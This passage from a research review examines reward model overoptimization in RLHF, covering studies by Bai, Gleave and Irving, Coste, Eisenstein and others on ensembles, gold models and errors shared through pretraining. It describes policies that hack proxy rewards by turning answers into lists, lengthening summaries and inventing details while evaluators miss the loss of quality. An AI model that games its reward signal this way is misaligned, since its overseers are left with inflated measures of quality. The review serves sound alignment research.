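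Their audit of real models used five small reward models, three built on DeBERTa, one on Gemma 2B and one on Mistral 7B. Two small language models, SmolLM2-360M and Qwen2.5-0.5B, wrote the responses, and a reward model built on Llama-3-8B served as the gold model. A panel of two DeBERTa models, the Gemma model and the Mistral model had an effective size of 1.56 judges on one generator's responses and 1.49 on the other's. For the best of 32 responses, going from a single judge to this panel cut the measured overstatement by 33% and 46%, but cut the loss of quality relative to the best candidate by only 10% and 16%.

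In the first illustration, the measured gap also falls faster than quality improves, but the comparison is weak evidence. Afrin and Shihab ran only one panel of four, so they couldn't separate the effect of panel size from the effect of the particular models in the panel, and they call the decreases descriptive. These figures also use the Llama model to define quality. Any noise in that model makes the 1.5 figure too low, and any error it shares with the panel makes the figure too high.

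They repeated the comparison more carefully on GSM8K, school maths word problems with known answers, and ran all 31 possible panels of the five models on the same responses. Panels of five picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8) and overstated quality less. None of five more elaborate ways of using the judges, including CARE and weights computed from the error covariances, did detectably better than the plain average. With all five judges and 32 candidates, the average picked a correct answer for 10% of prompts, although a correct answer was available for about 37%. An exact checker decided which answers were correct, so this result doesn't depend on a gold model. However, the test was harsh because the 360-million-parameter generator got only 3% of its answers right.

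To see how much the choice of gold model matters, they scored responses from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with both the Llama-3-8B model and the one built on Mistral 7B. On GSM8K, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.42. On open-ended prompts, which have no exact answer and are where researchers most need a gold model, it was −0.21, so the two models tended to rank the responses in opposite orders. The estimated quality loss on those prompts was 4.0 with one gold model and 7.3 with the other. They had also planned a check on HumanEval, a set of programming problems with automatic tests, but none of the generated programs passed.

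The negative correlation shows that at least one of the two models measures quality poorly on open-ended prompts. It doesn't show that their errors are independent, which the two-anchor correction requires. Afrin and Shihab don't treat it as evidence of independence, and they regard the correction as tested only in simulation.

They also tried to derive a certificate from the theory, meaning an upper limit on the winner's error that holds with a stated probability. For each of 80 maths prompts, they used each of the two anchors to estimate the errors of two responses, and subtracted one error from the other to remove the prompt offset. They then multiplied the two anchors' differences together. Half the average of these products estimates the error variance, because the difference between two independent errors has twice the variance of either one. The median estimate was 0.017, but the margin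 for sampling error with only 80 pairs was about 0.61. In all 855 combinations of panel, averaging rule and search size, the resulting limit was no tighter than the one already implied by the range of the scores. Afrin and Shihab call the certificate "valid but uninformative" and estimate that a useful one would need about 100,000 pairs.

In a last experiment, Afrin and Shihab tested whether disagreement between judges is useful for choosing training data. They trained a policy with direct preference optimization, which learns from preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. One version used the prompts on which the judges disagreed most, and the other used random prompts. Over three training runs, a held-out judge scored the first version 0.023 higher, with a 95% interval from −0.023 to 0.069. That interval is too wide to show whether choosing prompts by disagreement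 helps, and the held-out judge may share errors with the judges that labelled the data. None of the audits included human ratings.

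## Experiments with reward models built on one pretrained model

Researchers had been scoring one reward model with another, and averaging several together, since 2022, before Afrin and Shihab published their theory in 2026. In the early studies, the proxies started from the same pretrained model, or at least the same pretraining recipe, and differed only in the data or random seed used for fine-tuning. Comparing such models can reveal errors that arise during fine-tuning, but it reveals little about errors they all inherit from pretraining.

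### Two halves of one dataset

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested how far the policy behind an early Anthropic assistant exploited its reward model. They write that a rigorous test would have crowdworkers compare snapshots of the policy from different stages of training. Because this is slow and expensive, they also used a method modeled on a held-out test set. They trained a "train" reward model on one half of their human comparisons and a "test" reward model on the other half. They then optimized a policy against the train model and scored its responses with both models. If the train model's score rises above the test model's, the policy has found something that only the train model overrates.

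They did this at seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In one set of runs, every policy trained against a 52-billion-parameter reward model, and in another each policy trained against a reward model of its own size. Test models of all seven sizes then scored each policy. To make the scores comparable, the researchers subtracted each model's average score on several thousand held-out examples.

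The train and test scores agreed closely for about the first 150,000 training samples, then diverged, with the train model giving the higher average. Bai and colleagues describe the gap's direction and timing in words but show its size only as the distance between curves in a plot. They concluded that RLHF becomes less robust as scores rise and that larger reward models are more robust than smaller ones.

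Splitting the human feedback in half could detect only some kinds of error. Every reward model in the project was pretrained on ordinary text, then on comparisons built from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, and finally fine-tuned on human feedback. Only the fine-tuning data differed between the two halves. Both halves came from the same data collection, and 52-billion-parameter models had written almost all the responses. The gap between the two reward models' scores therefore measures how much the policy exploited chance features of one half of the comparisons. An ordinary test set has the same limitation, because it can reveal overfitting to a sample but not a flaw in how the whole dataset was collected.

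The shared data matter most at high scores, where the policy ends up. Bai and colleagues attribute the loss of robustness there to a lack of training data. If a dataset has few excellent responses, each half of it has fewer still, so the train and test models both have to extrapolate over the same region. Bai and colleagues call the experiment inconclusive because the two models "may exhibit correlated robustness failures". This caveat is a better guide than their other claim, that the test model doesn't share the train model's overconfidence because it learned from different data. Eisenstein and colleagues later objected that both models had the same pretraining data.

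Bai and colleagues also ran the more expensive test, on a later policy. Crowdworkers talked with snapshots of it and chose between their responses, and the researchers turned these choices into Elo scores, a rating system from chess. The reward model significantly overestimated these scores. Part of the discrepancy arose because the reward model had scored single responses at the end of existing conversations, while the crowdworkers held whole conversations with the policy. Much of the discrepancy, but not all, disappeared when the reward model scored the crowdworkers' conversations. The policy, data and response lengths differed from those in the split-data test, so the two gaps can't be compared directly. Still, the crowdworkers' choices could reveal an error common to both halves of the dataset, which the split-data test could not detect.

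### Disagreement as a predictor of error

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested whether disagreement among reward models shows where they are likely to be wrong. They made copies of one small language model from DeepMind's Gopher family, gave each copy its own randomly initialized final layer, and fine-tuned the whole network on human comparisons of summaries. To make the copies differ more, they randomly gave each comparison either double weight or no weight, with equal probability, separately for each copy.

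The first test was active learning, in which an algorithm chooses which examples people should label. From about 93,000 comparisons, the algorithm chose 4,096 to learn from, each time picking the most promising of 16 random candidates. One version picked the comparison on which the ensemble's members disagreed most. Another followed the preferences of a randomly chosen member, and a third picked the comparison about which a single model was least confident. Over five training runs, none of these did significantly better than choosing at random.

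This could have happened even if disagreement were a good guide to error, for instance if all the comparisons were about equally informative, so Gleave and Irving also measured the relationship directly. They trained an oracle reward model on all the human data. They then trained ensembles on a subset of the comparisons, with labels drawn from the oracle's predictions, and measured how far each ensemble's predictions fell from the oracle's. The rank correlation between this error and the variance among ensemble members was 0.25 for ensembles of three and 0.36 for ensembles of 42. Even at 0.36, disagreement explained only about 13% of the variation in error. Varying the data made no significant difference.

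The oracle had the same role as the gold model in Gao's later design, so the experiment couldn't detect mistakes that the ensemble shared with the oracle. The correlation of 0.36 therefore covers only errors that the oracle could reveal, and the correlation with errors that a person would notice is probably lower.

Gleave and Irving suspected that disagreement was a poor guide because the ensemble's members all came from one pretrained model and were too similar. They write that staying close to the pretrained model lets a reward model learn from few comparisons but leaves the ensemble with little diversity. In earlier work on simulated robots and Atari games, choosing data by ensemble disagreement had helped in about three quarters of the tasks. Most research on ensembles had trained the models from scratch, so their members could differ more.

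This explanation fits the results, but Gleave and Irving never varied the pretrained model, so they didn't test it. They studied only summarization, where random selection may be hard to beat. They thought ensembles of thousands of models might give adequate estimates, since the correlation rose with the number of members, but they favored training several language models separately.

### Five Pythia proxies and a LLaMA-sized gold model

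Coste and colleagues say they were the first to use ensembles against overoptimization in language models, in a paper later published at ICLR 2024. They built their proxies from Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes of 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Each ensemble had five proxies of one size, trained on the same data with the same settings. Only the random seed differed, which set the final layer's starting values and the order of the training data. The policy was also a Pythia model, with 1.4 billion parameters.

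For each of 46,000 prompts, the policy wrote two responses and the gold model decided which was better. In some runs the researchers flipped 25% of these labels at random. They optimized with best-of-n sampling, using n up to 12,500 (a KL divergence of about 8.4), and with 3,000 steps of PPO.

The gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model from *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for simulating RLHF experiments cheaply. It was almost certainly built on Meta's LLaMA 7B, which has the same number of parameters and is the base of AlpacaFarm's instruction-following model. That would put it in a different pretrained family from the proxies.

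To combine the scores R₁ to R₅ that the five proxies give a response, Coste and colleagues tried three rules:

- The mean score is the average of the five.
- The worst-case score is the lowest of the five.
- The uncertainty-weighted score is the mean minus λ times the variance of the five, where λ sets how heavily disagreement counts against a response.

The mean does little to stop a policy from exploiting one badly mistaken proxy, since a single very high score pulls up the average. The other two rules are conservative, because they mark a response down when one proxy scores it much higher than the rest do. The table shows this with invented scores and λ = 0.5.

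| Response | Scores from five proxies | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty-weighted | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, and rated correctly | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Overrated by one proxy | 1, 1, 1, 1, 8 | 2.4 | 1 | −1.52 | 1 |
| Overrated by all five | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Of the first two responses, the mean picks the wrong one, while both conservative rules pick the right one. All three rules rank the last response first because the proxies agree on it.

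In best-of-n sampling with the 44-million-parameter proxies and noise-free labels, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average for a single proxy. With 25% label noise the gain was about 75%, although the abstract puts it at up to 70%. The conservative rules did not overoptimize in either case, but averaging the proxies' scores did when the labels were noisy.

With PPO, the conservative rules reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only when the researchers added a small KL penalty (weight 0.01). A single proxy needed a penalty 20 times as large, which reduced performance considerably. Coste and colleagues claim that conservative optimization "practically eliminates overoptimization" for best-of-n sampling and, with the small penalty, prevents it for PPO.

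The percentages are hard to interpret because a reward model's scale has no fixed zero point. An appendix gives win rates, which don't have this problem. With 44-million-parameter proxies and noisy labels, the uncertainty-weighted rule's best-of-n choice had a higher gold score than a single proxy's choice on about 58% of prompts. With 1.3-billion-parameter proxies, it did so on about 74%. These are solid improvements, though a 58% win rate sounds more modest than a 75% gain.

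### Why this design favours ensembles

Averaging reduces errors that differ between proxies, and the design of Coste and colleagues produced many such errors. They added the 25% label noise partly because overoptimization was otherwise hard to observe at the levels of best-of-n sampling they could run, as they explain in a plot caption. All five proxies were trained on the same flipped labels, but the flips were unrelated to the content of the responses, and the proxies seem to have fitted them differently. At the start of PPO, the variance among the proxies was much higher with noisy labels than with clean ones. The gold model's scores contained none of this noise, so they could show both the damage it did and how much of that damage the ensemble repaired.

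Real labelling errors are often less random. Gleave and Irving recall an early OpenAI project in which a model trained on 60,000 comparisons learned to summarize articles by copying their opening sentences. The researchers thought that hurried labellers had preferred copied sentences because copying is an easy way to guarantee accuracy. Five proxies trained on those labels would probably all favour copying, whatever their random seeds, and none of the three rules would correct that.

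As in the Gao design, the gold model's mistakes are treated as correct. Averaging five proxies reduces only their errors in predicting the gold model's preferences. The ensemble is therefore a better copy of the gold model than any single proxy, and the gains of 30% and 75% measure that improvement. How much of the gain would remain in a human evaluation depends on the gold model's error on the responses that optimization selects, which the experiment doesn't measure.

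No person or second judge evaluated the results systematically, and the win rates also come from the gold model's scores. The only outside check is an appendix in which Coste and colleagues print and comment on responses to two prompts. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the policy trained with PPO against a single proxy keeps repeating that the airport is a major hub, which is clearly overoptimization. Policies trained with the conservative rules give more readable responses, which the researchers call strong.

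But many of the details in those responses are wrong. With the uncertainty-weighted rule, the PPO policy puts Seattle-Tacoma airport about 70 miles east of the city, but it is roughly 14 miles south of downtown. With the worst-case rule, the policy gives the distance as 43 miles and lists the Aquarium of the Pacific, in California, among the nearby attractions. Best-of-n sampling with the uncertainty-weighted rule chose a response that names the right airport but adds a distance of 23.7 miles and an "estimated time of arrival". Presumably at least one of the 12,500 candidates named the airport without adding details. A small policy will invent details under any reward, and two prompts aren't enough to tell how common the problem is. But the policies still invented details in runs where overoptimization had disappeared according to the gold model's scores.

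### What the different model families add

The strongest argument for the result is that the proxies and the gold model came from different families. If Pythia's pretraining had left all five proxies with a weakness that LLaMA's did not, the policy could have exploited it, raising the ensemble's score while the gold score fell. With the small KL penalty this didn't happen, even when the researchers extended PPO from 3,000 steps to 10,000. In this setting, five seeds of one small model don't share errors that are easy to exploit and would lower a LLaMA-based gold model's score. Gao and colleagues had weaker grounds for this conclusion because their proxies and gold model had the same architecture.

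The PPO runs without a KL penalty suggest the opposite. Coste and colleagues note that the worst-case rule prevents overoptimization as long as at least one proxy doesn't overrate the response. The policy still overoptimized the worst-case score, so all five proxies probably overrated the resulting responses relative to the gold model. Alternatively, one proxy may have scored consistently lower than the others, so that the minimum mostly followed that proxy. If the first explanation is right, the runs revealed an error shared by all five proxies, and the KL penalty worked by keeping the policy away from responses where that error occurs.

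Using different model families also gives limited protection, because the proxies still learned from the gold model's labels and because two families trained largely on public text may share weaknesses.

### Repeating the experiment with cleaner labels

Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025) report the fullest repetition in *Reusing Embeddings*. They wanted to show that reward model research doesn't need expensive hardware, so they didn't fine-tune any language models. They used Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, to turn each prompt and response into a list of 2,048 numbers, then trained small models on a CPU to predict a gold reward model's preferences from those lists. Some were neural networks with fewer than 600,000 parameters, and others were built from decision trees. Each ensemble averaged ten of these small models.

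They trained 12,000 models in less than a day, covering two tasks, three response-writing models, four levels of label quality and five dataset sizes, with five repetitions of each. The labels were wrong about 45%, 40%, 30% or 5% of the time. Errors were more common when the gold model gave two responses similar scores, which is closer to how people make mistakes than Coste's random flips.

Ensembles significantly outperformed single models, which confirms the main finding of Coste and colleagues. The benefit shrank as the labels improved and was smallest when about 5% of them were wrong. The decision-tree models generally gained more from averaging than the neural networks did.

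Every member of these ensembles takes the same fixed representation of the text from Gemma-2B, so if Gemma-2B represents an accurate response and an inaccurate one identically, each of the ten members gives both the same score. Ensembles still helped, but the gain can't have come from differences in how the members represented the text. It came from averaging the different ways in which small models fit noisy labels, which also explains why ensembles helped less when the labels were cleaner. Sun and colleagues attribute the improvement to "conservative modeling approaches", but they only averaged the members' predictions, which Coste and colleagues say is not conservative.

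The replication shares the original's main weakness, which is that a gold reward model both labels the data and evaluates the result. It also applies less optimization pressure, going no further than best-of-500 sampling (a KL divergence of about 5) and using no reinforcement learning. The study is therefore good evidence that ensembles filter out label noise, but little evidence on whether they prevent the overoptimization that PPO causes.

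Other papers from 2025 describe ensembles more cautiously than Coste and colleagues did. *PIRA*, which proposes a different way to train reward models, says they provide "partial robustness". *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* concludes that ensembles mitigate reward hacking but can't eliminate it without extra information about off-distribution responses. Both rely on earlier experiments, including the study by Eisenstein and colleagues that also varied pretraining.

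### Cheaper ensembles

An ensemble of five reward models needs five times the memory during training, so researchers have looked for versions that use less memory. Most of these make the members more alike.

One approach uses LoRA, which freezes a pretrained model and trains a small set of additional weights called an adapter. Each member of a LoRA ensemble is a separate adapter on the same frozen model. Zhang and colleagues describe a version with a training penalty that pushes the adapters to differ from one another. The penalty can increase disagreement between members, but they all still share the same frozen weights. Coste's proxies, by contrast, could move away from their common starting point in every layer.

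Zhang and colleagues avoid ensembles altogether and estimate uncertainty from a single reward model. They take the representation e of a response that reaches the model's final layer and compare it with the representations of the responses in the training data. The uncertainty is

b √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e),

where M summarizes the training representations and b is a constant that depends on the data. The value is small when the response resembles the training examples and large when it doesn't. This could flag some off-distribution responses that every member of an ensemble overrates, because it doesn't rely on disagreement. But the pretrained model still largely determines what counts as a resemblance. If it represents a confident falsehood much like the accurate answers in the training data, the estimated uncertainty will be low.

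Weight averaging, which Ramé and colleagues proposed for reward models in 2024, merges several fine-tuned models into one by averaging each weight across them. The merged reward model takes no more compute to run than a single member. This works only if a given weight plays a similar role in every member, which is reasonable to expect when all of them start from the same pretrained weights. Directly averaging models pretrained from different random starting points would generally produce a useless network. Because only one model remains after merging, there is no disagreement between members to measure.

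## The experiment that varied pretraining: five T5 seeds

Gleave and Irving blamed the weakness of their ensemble on its single pretrained model, but didn't test this by varying that model. Eisenstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research did so in a paper published in December 2023. They pretrained the same language model several times from scratch, changing only the random seed, and built reward models on each copy. This let them separate errors that arise in pretraining from errors that arise in fine-tuning.

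### Twenty-five reward models with nearly the same accuracy

The researchers used T5, a family of open Google language models that learn by filling in gaps in text. They pretrained five models at each of three sizes: 220 million parameters (T5-base), 770 million (T5-large) and 3 billion (T5-XL). The training text was C4, a large collection of web pages. The seed determined each model's starting weights and which sample of C4 it was trained on. No run completed a full pass through C4, so the five models of each size were trained on different pages.

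They then fine-tuned each pretrained model into a reward model five times, again changing only the seed. This gave 25 reward models for each size and task, or 225 in all. There were three tasks:

- TL;DR asks for a short summary of a Reddit post. The reward models learned from OpenAI's human comparisons of such summaries.
- Helpfulness asks for an assistant's next turn in a conversation. The reward models learned from half of a set of 44,000 human comparisons that Anthropic had collected, and the other half went to training the policy.
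- XSum/NLI asks for a summary of a news article that the article supports. The reward model here is a natural language inference (NLI) model, which estimates whether one text follows from another, so it learns nothing about which summaries people like.

Bradley–Terry training leaves each prompt's scores free to shift by a constant, so the researchers added a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair. This keeps the scores centred near zero and makes different models' scores comparable.

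The 25 models had almost the same accuracy on held-out examples of the same kind as the training data. At 3 billion parameters, the standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.8 points on TL;DR, 0.6 on Helpfulness and 0.5 on XSum/NLI. The largest standard deviation at any size on any task was 1.2 points. Test accuracy would have given a developer little reason to prefer one model to another.

The models may have learned different functions even though they are equally accurate. The training and test examples cover a limited range of responses, and many functions fit that range equally well but differ outside it. Researchers call a training procedure underspecified when it reliably gives good results on held-out data but variable results on data of a different kind. Optimizing a policy produces such data, so differences between the 25 models should appear there.

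### Models that share a pretraining seed overrate each other's choices

Eisenstein and colleagues first tested this with best-of-n sampling. They used one reward model to pick the best of 64 summaries or the best of 32 dialogue responses, then scored the winner with that model, the four others that shared its pretraining seed, and the twenty with a different pretraining seed. The table gives the average scores from the paper's appendix and the average score of a random response.

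| Task and proxy size | Random response | Winner, scored by the model that picked it | Winner, scored by models with the same pretraining seed | Winner, scored by models with a different pretraining seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 220M | 0.60 | 1.99 | 1.91 | 1.71 |
| TL;DR, 770M | 0.79 | 2.91 | 2.74 | 2.35 |
| TL;DR, 3B | 0.67 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |
| Helpfulness, 220M | 0.66 | 2.27 | 2.14 | 1.91 |
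| Helpfulness, 770M | 0.73 | 2.29 | 2.13 | 1.96 |
| Helpfulness, 3B | 0.59 | 2.29 | 2.10 | 1.96 |

In every row, the model that chose the winner rates it highest, which is normal when a model selects on its own errors. Models with the same pretraining seed rate it next highest, and models with a different seed rate it clearly lower. For the 3-billion-parameter models on TL;DR, the measured gap would be 0.25 if the gold model shared the proxy's pretraining seed and 0.53 if it did not. A gold model that shares the seed would therefore miss about half of the overstatement that a model with the same architecture and preference data but a different pretraining seed can reveal. Across the six rows, the same-seed gold model would reveal between 27% and 59% of that overstatement.

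On TL;DR at 3 billion parameters, 0.25 points of the proxy's score for the winner are error from the fine-tuning seed, because models that share only the pretraining seed don't give them. Another 0.28 points are error from the pretraining seed. If all 25 models overrate the winner, that error is part of the 2.35 points that models with different seeds still give it, and the table can't separate it from real quality. All 25 models have the same architecture, source of pretraining text and human labels, so there is no reason to think this shared error is small.

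The paper correctly states that the gap between same-seed and different-seed scores doesn't disappear with scale, but the pattern differs between the two tasks. On TL;DR the gap is 0.21 at the smallest size, 0.40 at the middle one and 0.28 at the largest. On Helpfulness it falls steadily, from 0.23 to 0.17 to 0.13. But at every size on Helpfulness, the model that picked the response still scores it about 0.33 to 0.36 higher than models with a different pretraining seed do. In the larger models, then, more of the error seems to come from the fine-tuning seed and less from the pretraining seed. Three sizes on two tasks can't establish a trend, but nothing in these results suggests that a larger proxy solves the problem.

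The pretraining seed also affects which response the user receives. Given the same 16 summaries, two 3-billion-parameter models picked the same one 57% of the time if they shared a pretraining seed and 40% of the time if they didn't. With 64 summaries the figures were 43% and 26%, compared with about 2% for random choice. So models with nearly identical test accuracy usually chose different summaries when they had 64 to choose from.

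On TL;DR, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train policies against a single reward model and tracked the rank correlation between different reward models' scores as the policies changed. The reward models agreed less about the optimized policies' outputs than about ordinary outputs, and models with different pretraining seeds agreed less than those with the same seed. The paper reports these correlations only as plotted curves.

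### How much an ensemble of separate pretrainings gains

Errors that differ between pretraining seeds should shrink when several seeds are averaged. Eisenstein and colleagues compared pretrain ensembles, whose five members each have a different pretraining seed, with finetune ensembles, whose five members share one pretraining seed. They combined the members' scores by taking the mean, the median, the minimum, or the mean minus the standard deviation. They used the larger T5-XXL reward model as the gold model.

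The next table gives win rates for best-of-n sampling with 64 candidates for TL;DR and 32 for Helpfulness. A win is a prompt on which the T5-XXL model scored the chosen response above a response from the initial policy. Both ensembles average their members' scores.

| Task and proxy size | Single model | Finetune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 220M | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
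| TL;DR, 770M | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| TL;DR, 3B | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Helpfulness, 220M | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Helpfulness, 770M | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Helpfulness, 3B | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

The pretrain ensemble does best in every row. On TL;DR at 3 billion parameters, it cuts the share of prompts lost by about a third, from 14.7% to 10%, while the finetune ensemble cuts it to 12.7%. These gains are useful, but a single larger model can provide some of them with fewer total parameters. On TL;DR, an ensemble of five 770-million-parameter models, with 3.9 billion parameters in total, does about as well as a single 3-billion-parameter model. Five of the smallest models, with 1.1 billion parameters in total, do worse there than a single 770-million-parameter model. On Helpfulness, the ensemble of 770-million-parameter models does slightly better than the single 3-billion-parameter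 model.

The choice of rule mattered little. The conservative rules, which Coste and colleagues had found safest, did slightly better than the mean on TL;DR with the smallest proxies. Elsewhere, the mean was usually the best or close to it.

Reinforcement learning is a harder test of the ensembles. The researchers trained a separate policy for 20,000 steps at each KL penalty weight. With the smallest proxies on Helpfulness and the mean as the ensemble rule, the T5-XXL model's average scores for the finished policies were as follows.

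| Weight of the KL penalty | Single model | Finetune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

With a strong penalty, the three methods perform almost equally well. As the penalty weakens, the single model's policy loses all its gains and more, the finetune ensemble delays the loss by one step, and the pretrain ensemble peaks later and loses much less. The pretrain ensemble's score still falls at the end, so separate pretraining delayed overoptimization here but did not prevent it.

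With larger proxies, the two kinds of ensemble differed less. On TL;DR, with 3-billion-parameter proxies and the weakest penalty, the finetune ensemble scored 2.36 and the pretrain ensemble 2.37, against 1.73 for a single model. Policies trained with the same penalty can end up at different distances from the initial policy, so this isn't quite a fair comparison. When the researchers plotted scores against KL divergence from the initial policy, pretrain ensembles were consistently better. The T5-XXL score of policies trained with pretrain ensembles fell only with the smallest proxies. By the T5-XXL gold model's scores, then, five large proxies with different pretraining seeds nearly solve the problem.

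### Two evaluators that disagreed about reward hacking

Eisenstein and colleagues repeated part of the evaluation with PaLM-2-Large, the prompted judge, which, unlike T5-XXL, was not trained on the proxies' preference data. The judge was expensive to run, so they used it only on policies optimized against the 3-billion-parameter proxies.

The two evaluators agreed on which methods are better. When PaLM-2 judged the best-of-n outputs, ensembles significantly outperformed single reward models on both tasks (p < 0.001). Pretrain ensembles also had significantly higher win rates than finetune ensembles on TL;DR with 64 candidates (p < 0.001), but the two did not differ significantly on Helpfulness with 32 candidates.

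T5-XXL scores and PaLM-2 win rates gave conflicting evidence on whether policies trained with reinforcement learning were overoptimized. The appendix gives T5-XXL scores for 14 series of policies trained against 3-billion-parameter proxies, seven for each task (three combination rules for each kind of ensemble, plus the single model). In 13 of the series, the score rose each time the KL penalty was weakened. The exception was the single model on Helpfulness, where the score fell from 2.32 to 2.25 at the last step. These scores alone would suggest that overoptimization barely occurs at this size. But win rates judged by PaLM-2 fell as KL divergence grew. The paper only plots these win rates, so the exact size of the fall is hard to state.

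Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that a fine-tuned evaluator can overestimate performance when it was trained on the same preference data as the proxies. The theory of shared errors predicts this, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because the evaluators differed in several other ways.

The T5-XXL model comes from the same family as the proxies, whose standard pretraining also uses C4, while PaLM-2 comes from a different family with different pretraining. The T5-XXL model was fine-tuned to score responses, whereas PaLM-2 had general instruction tuning and compared two responses at a time, using a prompt that other researchers had written. The measures also differed. For reinforcement learning, the appendix reports the T5-XXL model's average score, which can rise while the number of wins falls if a few responses see their scores rise a lot. On Helpfulness, the policy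 was a small PaLM-2 model, so the PaLM-2 judge was comparing two responses from its own family.

Any of these differences could account for part of the disagreement, as could PaLM-2's own errors. Isolating the effect of the labels would require an evaluator that differs from T5-XXL only in its preference data, such as a second T5-XXL model fine-tuned on comparisons from other labellers. The researchers collected no human ratings, so they can't show which evaluator was closer to the truth. Even without a known cause, the result is important for judging gold models. Both evaluators would have led a developer to choose an ensemble over a single model, but only one would have given them reason to stop training sooner.

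### Exploits that separate pretraining did not remove

Eisenstein and colleagues then compared the outputs of policies trained against a pretrain ensemble of 770-million-parameter models with the outputs of policies trained against each of its members, and with the human preference data where these existed. They describe five dramatic changes in the outputs, none of which the ensemble prevented.

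On Helpfulness, the policy learned to answer with lists. Lists made up about 8% of the responses in the preference data, with roughly the same share among preferred and rejected responses. After reinforcement learning, about half of the outputs were lists, both when the ensemble provided the reward and when any of three of its five members did so alone. The labellers didn't favour lists, so the reward models can't simply have copied that preference from them. The models may have learned to reward something that often goes with lists, such as an appearance of thoroughness, or the preference for lists may come from pretraining. The other two members didn't drive the share up to half, but three were enough to make the ensemble's mean reward favour lists.

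On TL;DR, both the summaries and the longest passage copied from the post became about twice as long. In the preference data, people slightly preferred longer summaries and slightly more copying. The policy turned these slight preferences into summaries that were much longer on average than those of any group in the data, preferred or rejected.

On XSum/NLI, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, probably because a summary with fewer specific claims has fewer that the article could contradict. The reward model may correctly score such a summary as consistent with the article, but its score ignores other aspects of quality, as does the score of a larger model trained on the same inference data. Ensembles brought only small gains on this task, and pretrain ensembles did hardly better than finetune ensembles. The researchers conjecture that every model learns the same easy way to get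 a high score.

The T5-XXL gold model gave its highest score to the run in which summaries doubled in length. The paper measures that doubling at a KL penalty of 0.01. A pretrain ensemble of the same size and rule scored 2.04 at that penalty, against 1.85 at 0.03 and 0.86 at 0.1. On Helpfulness, the run in which half of the answers became lists scored 2.10, against 1.50 for the run with twice the penalty.

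Eisenstein and colleagues counted formats and lengths, and the counts show that the policy had moved far outside the preference data while the gold model's score was still rising. Neither the counts nor the scores prove that the outputs got worse, because some people like lists and a longer summary can be a better one. The paper calls the high rewards spurious, and its opening figure includes a real response to a Helpfulness prompt that was wordy and off the point but scored highly with every member of an ensemble. But nobody rated the outputs, so the loss of quality is a judgement from inspection.

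### Why the models extrapolate alike

Ensembles estimate uncertainty reasonably well near the decision boundary, where two responses are about equally good and small differences between models can change which one scores higher. They tend to underestimate uncertainty far from the training data. Eisenstein and colleagues apply this earlier finding to reward models. During training, a policy moves away from the boundary because responses that the reward models score as clearly better bring it more reward. It can therefore reach a region where no training example constrains the models and they all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

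Suppose five reward models each learn how much to reward some feature x, such as length, from examples in which x lies between −1 and 1. Different seeds give them slightly different slopes of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. Within the training range, their scores differ by at most 0.4. If the policy then pushes x to 10, the scores range from 8 to 12, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1.4.

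The mean and standard deviation both grow tenfold between x = 1 and x = 10. The mean minus the standard deviation therefore rises from 0.86 to 8.6, so even this cautious rule still rewards the policy for increasing x. The variance grows with the square of x, so the uncertainty-weighted rule that Coste and colleagues used does eventually stop rewarding increases. With a weight of 0.5, this happens at x = 50, which is far too late if people stop wanting more of the feature at x = 2.

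The models hardly disagree about preferences. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the probability that a response at x = 10 beats one at x = 0 is 99.97% for the model with the lowest slope and 99.9994% for the one with the highest. All five are confidently wrong because they learned a sensible rule and had no data showing where it stops. A new pretraining seed changes the slope a little but doesn't supply the missing data. Afrin and Shihab showed that disagreement can't reveal this kind of shared error.

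The researchers expect the same failure in other methods that infer uncertainty from variation between models, such as randomly switching off parts of a network at each evaluation. They suggest instead measuring how far a response is from the preference data, as Zhang and colleagues do with a single model, because that distance doesn't depend on whether models agree.

### Whether newer reward models inherit from their base models

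The T5 models are small and old by current standards, and their pretraining runs differed only in the seed. Related research from 2025 and 2026 examines how much newer open models retain their base characteristics when developers turn them into reward models.

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, examined ten leading open reward models built on Google's Gemma 2 or Meta's Llama 3. They had each model score every entry in its vocabulary, about 256,000 for Gemma and 128,000 for Llama, as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained a reward model on each base with the same preference data. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the Llama-based model to variants of "Freedom". Across the ten models, the choice of base accounted for 27% of the variance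 in how differently they ranked the entries.

All ten models also overvalued frequent words. Pretraining is best at teaching how often words appear in ordinary text, so reward models of any family plausibly inherit this error. A gold model from another company would be unlikely to reveal it.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test of the base model's effect. They used lists of words that psychologists associate with agency (individual achievement and freedom) or communion (relationships and care). Llama-based reward models ranked agency words relatively higher as answers to positive questions, and Gemma-based ones ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for negative questions, such as what the worst thing ever is. The difference was medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations, and was already present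 in the pretrained models' word probabilities before any tuning.

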